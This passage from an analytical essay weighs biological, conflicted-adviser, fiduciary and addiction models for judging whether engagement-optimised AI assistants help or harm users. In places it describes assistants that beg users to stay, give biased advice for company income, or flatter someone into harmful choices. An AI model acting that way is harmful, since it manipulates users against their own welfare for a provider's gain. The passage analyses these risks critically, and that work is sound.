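Biologists use the word "deception" without implying blame or intent. A moth's wing markings may fool other animals, and the moth's genes benefit from their mistake. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no comparable interest, because its future does not depend on whether it fools a particular user. But the company deploying it may benefit. If the company kept a version that begs users to stay because that version prolonged conversations, the begging would come close to deception in the biological sense, even if nobody at the company meant to deceive.

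Calling an assistant a parasite can prejudge all of this, because in ordinary speech the word is an insult for someone who takes and gives nothing back. It also makes users sound passive. One defence of the word is that it directs attention to who gains, which is easy to forget when users praise a product. Boudry and Friederich agree that asking who gains is useful for ideas that spread without anyone planning it, such as superstitions and fads, because these can flourish while harming the people who hold them.

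Some critics find the biological analogy misleading when someone is doing the selecting. It is simpler to say that breeders like cocker spaniels' floppy ears than that the dogs' genes trick breeders into copying them by producing those ears. With an AI assistant, people can ask directly what the company earns and how, so a defence of the analogy gives more support to asking that question than to using the word "parasitic". The word is a fair description of a particular relationship once there is evidence that the user is worse off and the provider better off, but using it before then assumes what has to be shown.

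### The adviser with a conflict of interest

Economists and lawyers already have a way to analyse advisers who give useful advice but earn more when the client follows bad advice. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) applies the standard economic model, Crawford and Sobel's from 1982, to language models. The adviser knows a number $\omega$ that the user doesn't. The user wants to choose an action as close to $\omega$ as possible, but the adviser would prefer $\omega+b$, where $b$ is the adviser's bias. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the user can't check it.

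Suppose $\omega$ is how long someone should spend with an assistant tonight. It is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, and the loss grows with the square of the error. The assistant is biased towards an extra six minutes. A wary user who knows about this bias can't trust an exact recommendation. The most detailed advice they can believe is "short" if $\omega$ is below 18 minutes and "long" if it is above, and they respond by spending 9 or 39 minutes respectively. When $\omega$ is 18, the assistant's target is 24 minutes, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. A trusting user does what the assistant recommends.

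| Bias | Typical error without advice | Wary user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 17 minutes | 11 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | 20 minutes |

When the assistant's bias is small, the trusting user and the wary user both have a lower typical error (the square root of the average squared error) than they would without advice. The trusting user does best because the wary one discards some good advice. When the bias is large, the wary user ignores the assistant and loses nothing, while the trusting user ends up worse off than without it. Any bias above zero creates a conflict of interest, but the relationship is harmful only when the bias is large and the user doesn't allow for it. Real users rarely know the size of the bias, so many probably fall somewhere between the trusting user and the wary one.

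Lange develops the moral side of this model. He argues that a company whose assistant people use for months is a fiduciary. Like a trustee, it exercises judgement over important interests of people who can't adequately protect themselves. The company takes on this role by building the assistant to present itself as acting for the user and by inviting the user to rely on it. Lange thinks this can apply to companion apps and also to a general assistant that someone has customised and told a lot about their life.

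The company then owes its users four duties. It must not put its own interests above theirs (loyalty), must find out what might be harming them (care), may change the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship (good faith), and must tell them about important changes (candour). A trustee who invests a client's money in her own business breaks the duty of loyalty even if the investment succeeds. Similarly, a company that lets its interest in engagement shape an assistant can wrong users even if they are better off for using it.

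The adviser model explains some cases better than biology does. Lange argues that a company has already failed in its duty if it could detect a slowly accumulating harm and doesn't look, whereas a parasite can't be at fault for failing to investigate. He adds that closer monitoring gives the company more power over its users. The adviser model also helps before any harm has occurred, because people can often identify a conflict of interest from a company's income and targets, without a trial. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how language models behave when a company's advertising income conflicts with the user's welfare.

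The remedies are more specific too. Lange holds that a company must eliminate a conflict if it can, and otherwise keep the conflict from influencing its judgement. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. To limit the influence, he recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, and having outsiders review the training. Limiting the influence may be harder than in finance, where an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, because the company may train the assistant specifically to improve an engagement measure. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) suggests that the assistant itself should disclose conflicts. For example, Grok could remind users who owns it when they ask about Elon Musk.

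Lange's account is about what companies owe, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* notes that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty to users. Critics of earlier proposals to treat platforms as fiduciaries doubted that anyone could enforce such duties at the scale of digital platforms, and feared that the label would displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his proposal to long relationships and offering it as an addition to regulation. Even if he is right, a breach of loyalty does not show whether the user is better or worse off.

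### The economics of addiction

In the adviser model, a user can lose only through bad advice. Addiction can make someone worse off even when the assistant is honest and does exactly what they ask. Economists often model it by letting past use increase the desire for more use while also reducing wellbeing. In this invented example, $e_t$ is the number of hours a person uses an assistant in week $t$, and $S_t$ is their accumulated past use, half of which fades each week:

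$$U_t=(2+0.25\,S_t)\,e_t-\tfrac{1}{2}e_t^2-1.2\,S_t \qquad\qquad S_{t+1}=\tfrac{1}{2}S_t+e_t$$

The net effect $U_t$ is zero for someone who has never used the assistant. If the person chooses the hours that feel best each week and ignores the future, they use it more and benefit less:

| Week | Hours | Net effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −0.6 |
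| Eventually | 4.0 | −1.6 |

The assistant and the person's circumstances stay the same throughout, so only the history of use can explain why the net effect changes sign. Once the person has settled at four hours, a week without the assistant would give them a net effect of −9.6, so each week it seems better to continue.

*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) fits such models to real behaviour, first for all short-video users together and then for each user, and uses the fitted models to train a language model that imitates addictive viewing. A similar model of assistant use might identify people whose use is escalating, but a company could also use it to find the people most susceptible to addiction.

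Addiction research also focuses more on what users experience and how they recover. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people pursue endless questions. Someone who misses a fictional world may need different help from someone who misses a companion. The paper also describes symptoms, hooks and recovery strategies, and notes that AI companies rarely define addiction or check for it.

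An assistant can harm people without addicting them. For example, a single flattering conversation can persuade someone to end a good marriage. An economic model of addiction also doesn't require anyone to profit from the user's loss, so it applies equally to a free AI assistant that someone runs at home.

### What the continuum adds

The three models can classify the same case differently:

| Case | Continuum | Conflicted adviser | Addiction |
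|---|---|---|---|
| A company tunes an assistant for return visits, and the user is better off and in control | Mutualism | Possible breach of loyalty | None |
| A company with no conflict sells an assistant whose bad advice leaves a paying user worse off | Parasitism | No breach of loyalty, but perhaps one of care | None |
| Someone can't stop using a free model at home, and nobody earns anything from it | Harm without parasitism | No adviser | Addiction |

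Of the three models, only the continuum always requires comparing how both parties do together with how they would have done without each other. This is useful when the other models give reasons for concern but don't settle the decision. For example, a health service might know that the company behind a companion app profits from long conversations, and that a few patients use the app compulsively. Both facts are reasons for caution, but the app might still do most lonely patients more good than a waiting list. To decide whether to offer the app, the service would need to compare how patients fare with and without it.

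The continuum also allows a relationship to move towards either mutualism or parasitism. An addiction model can describe recovery, but it starts from a problem in the user, and a fiduciary analysis starts from the company's conduct. An ecologist would also consider the user's alternatives. Even if the app, the company and the patient stay the same, the app might be harmful while it keeps the patient from joining a local club, and helpful after the club closes.
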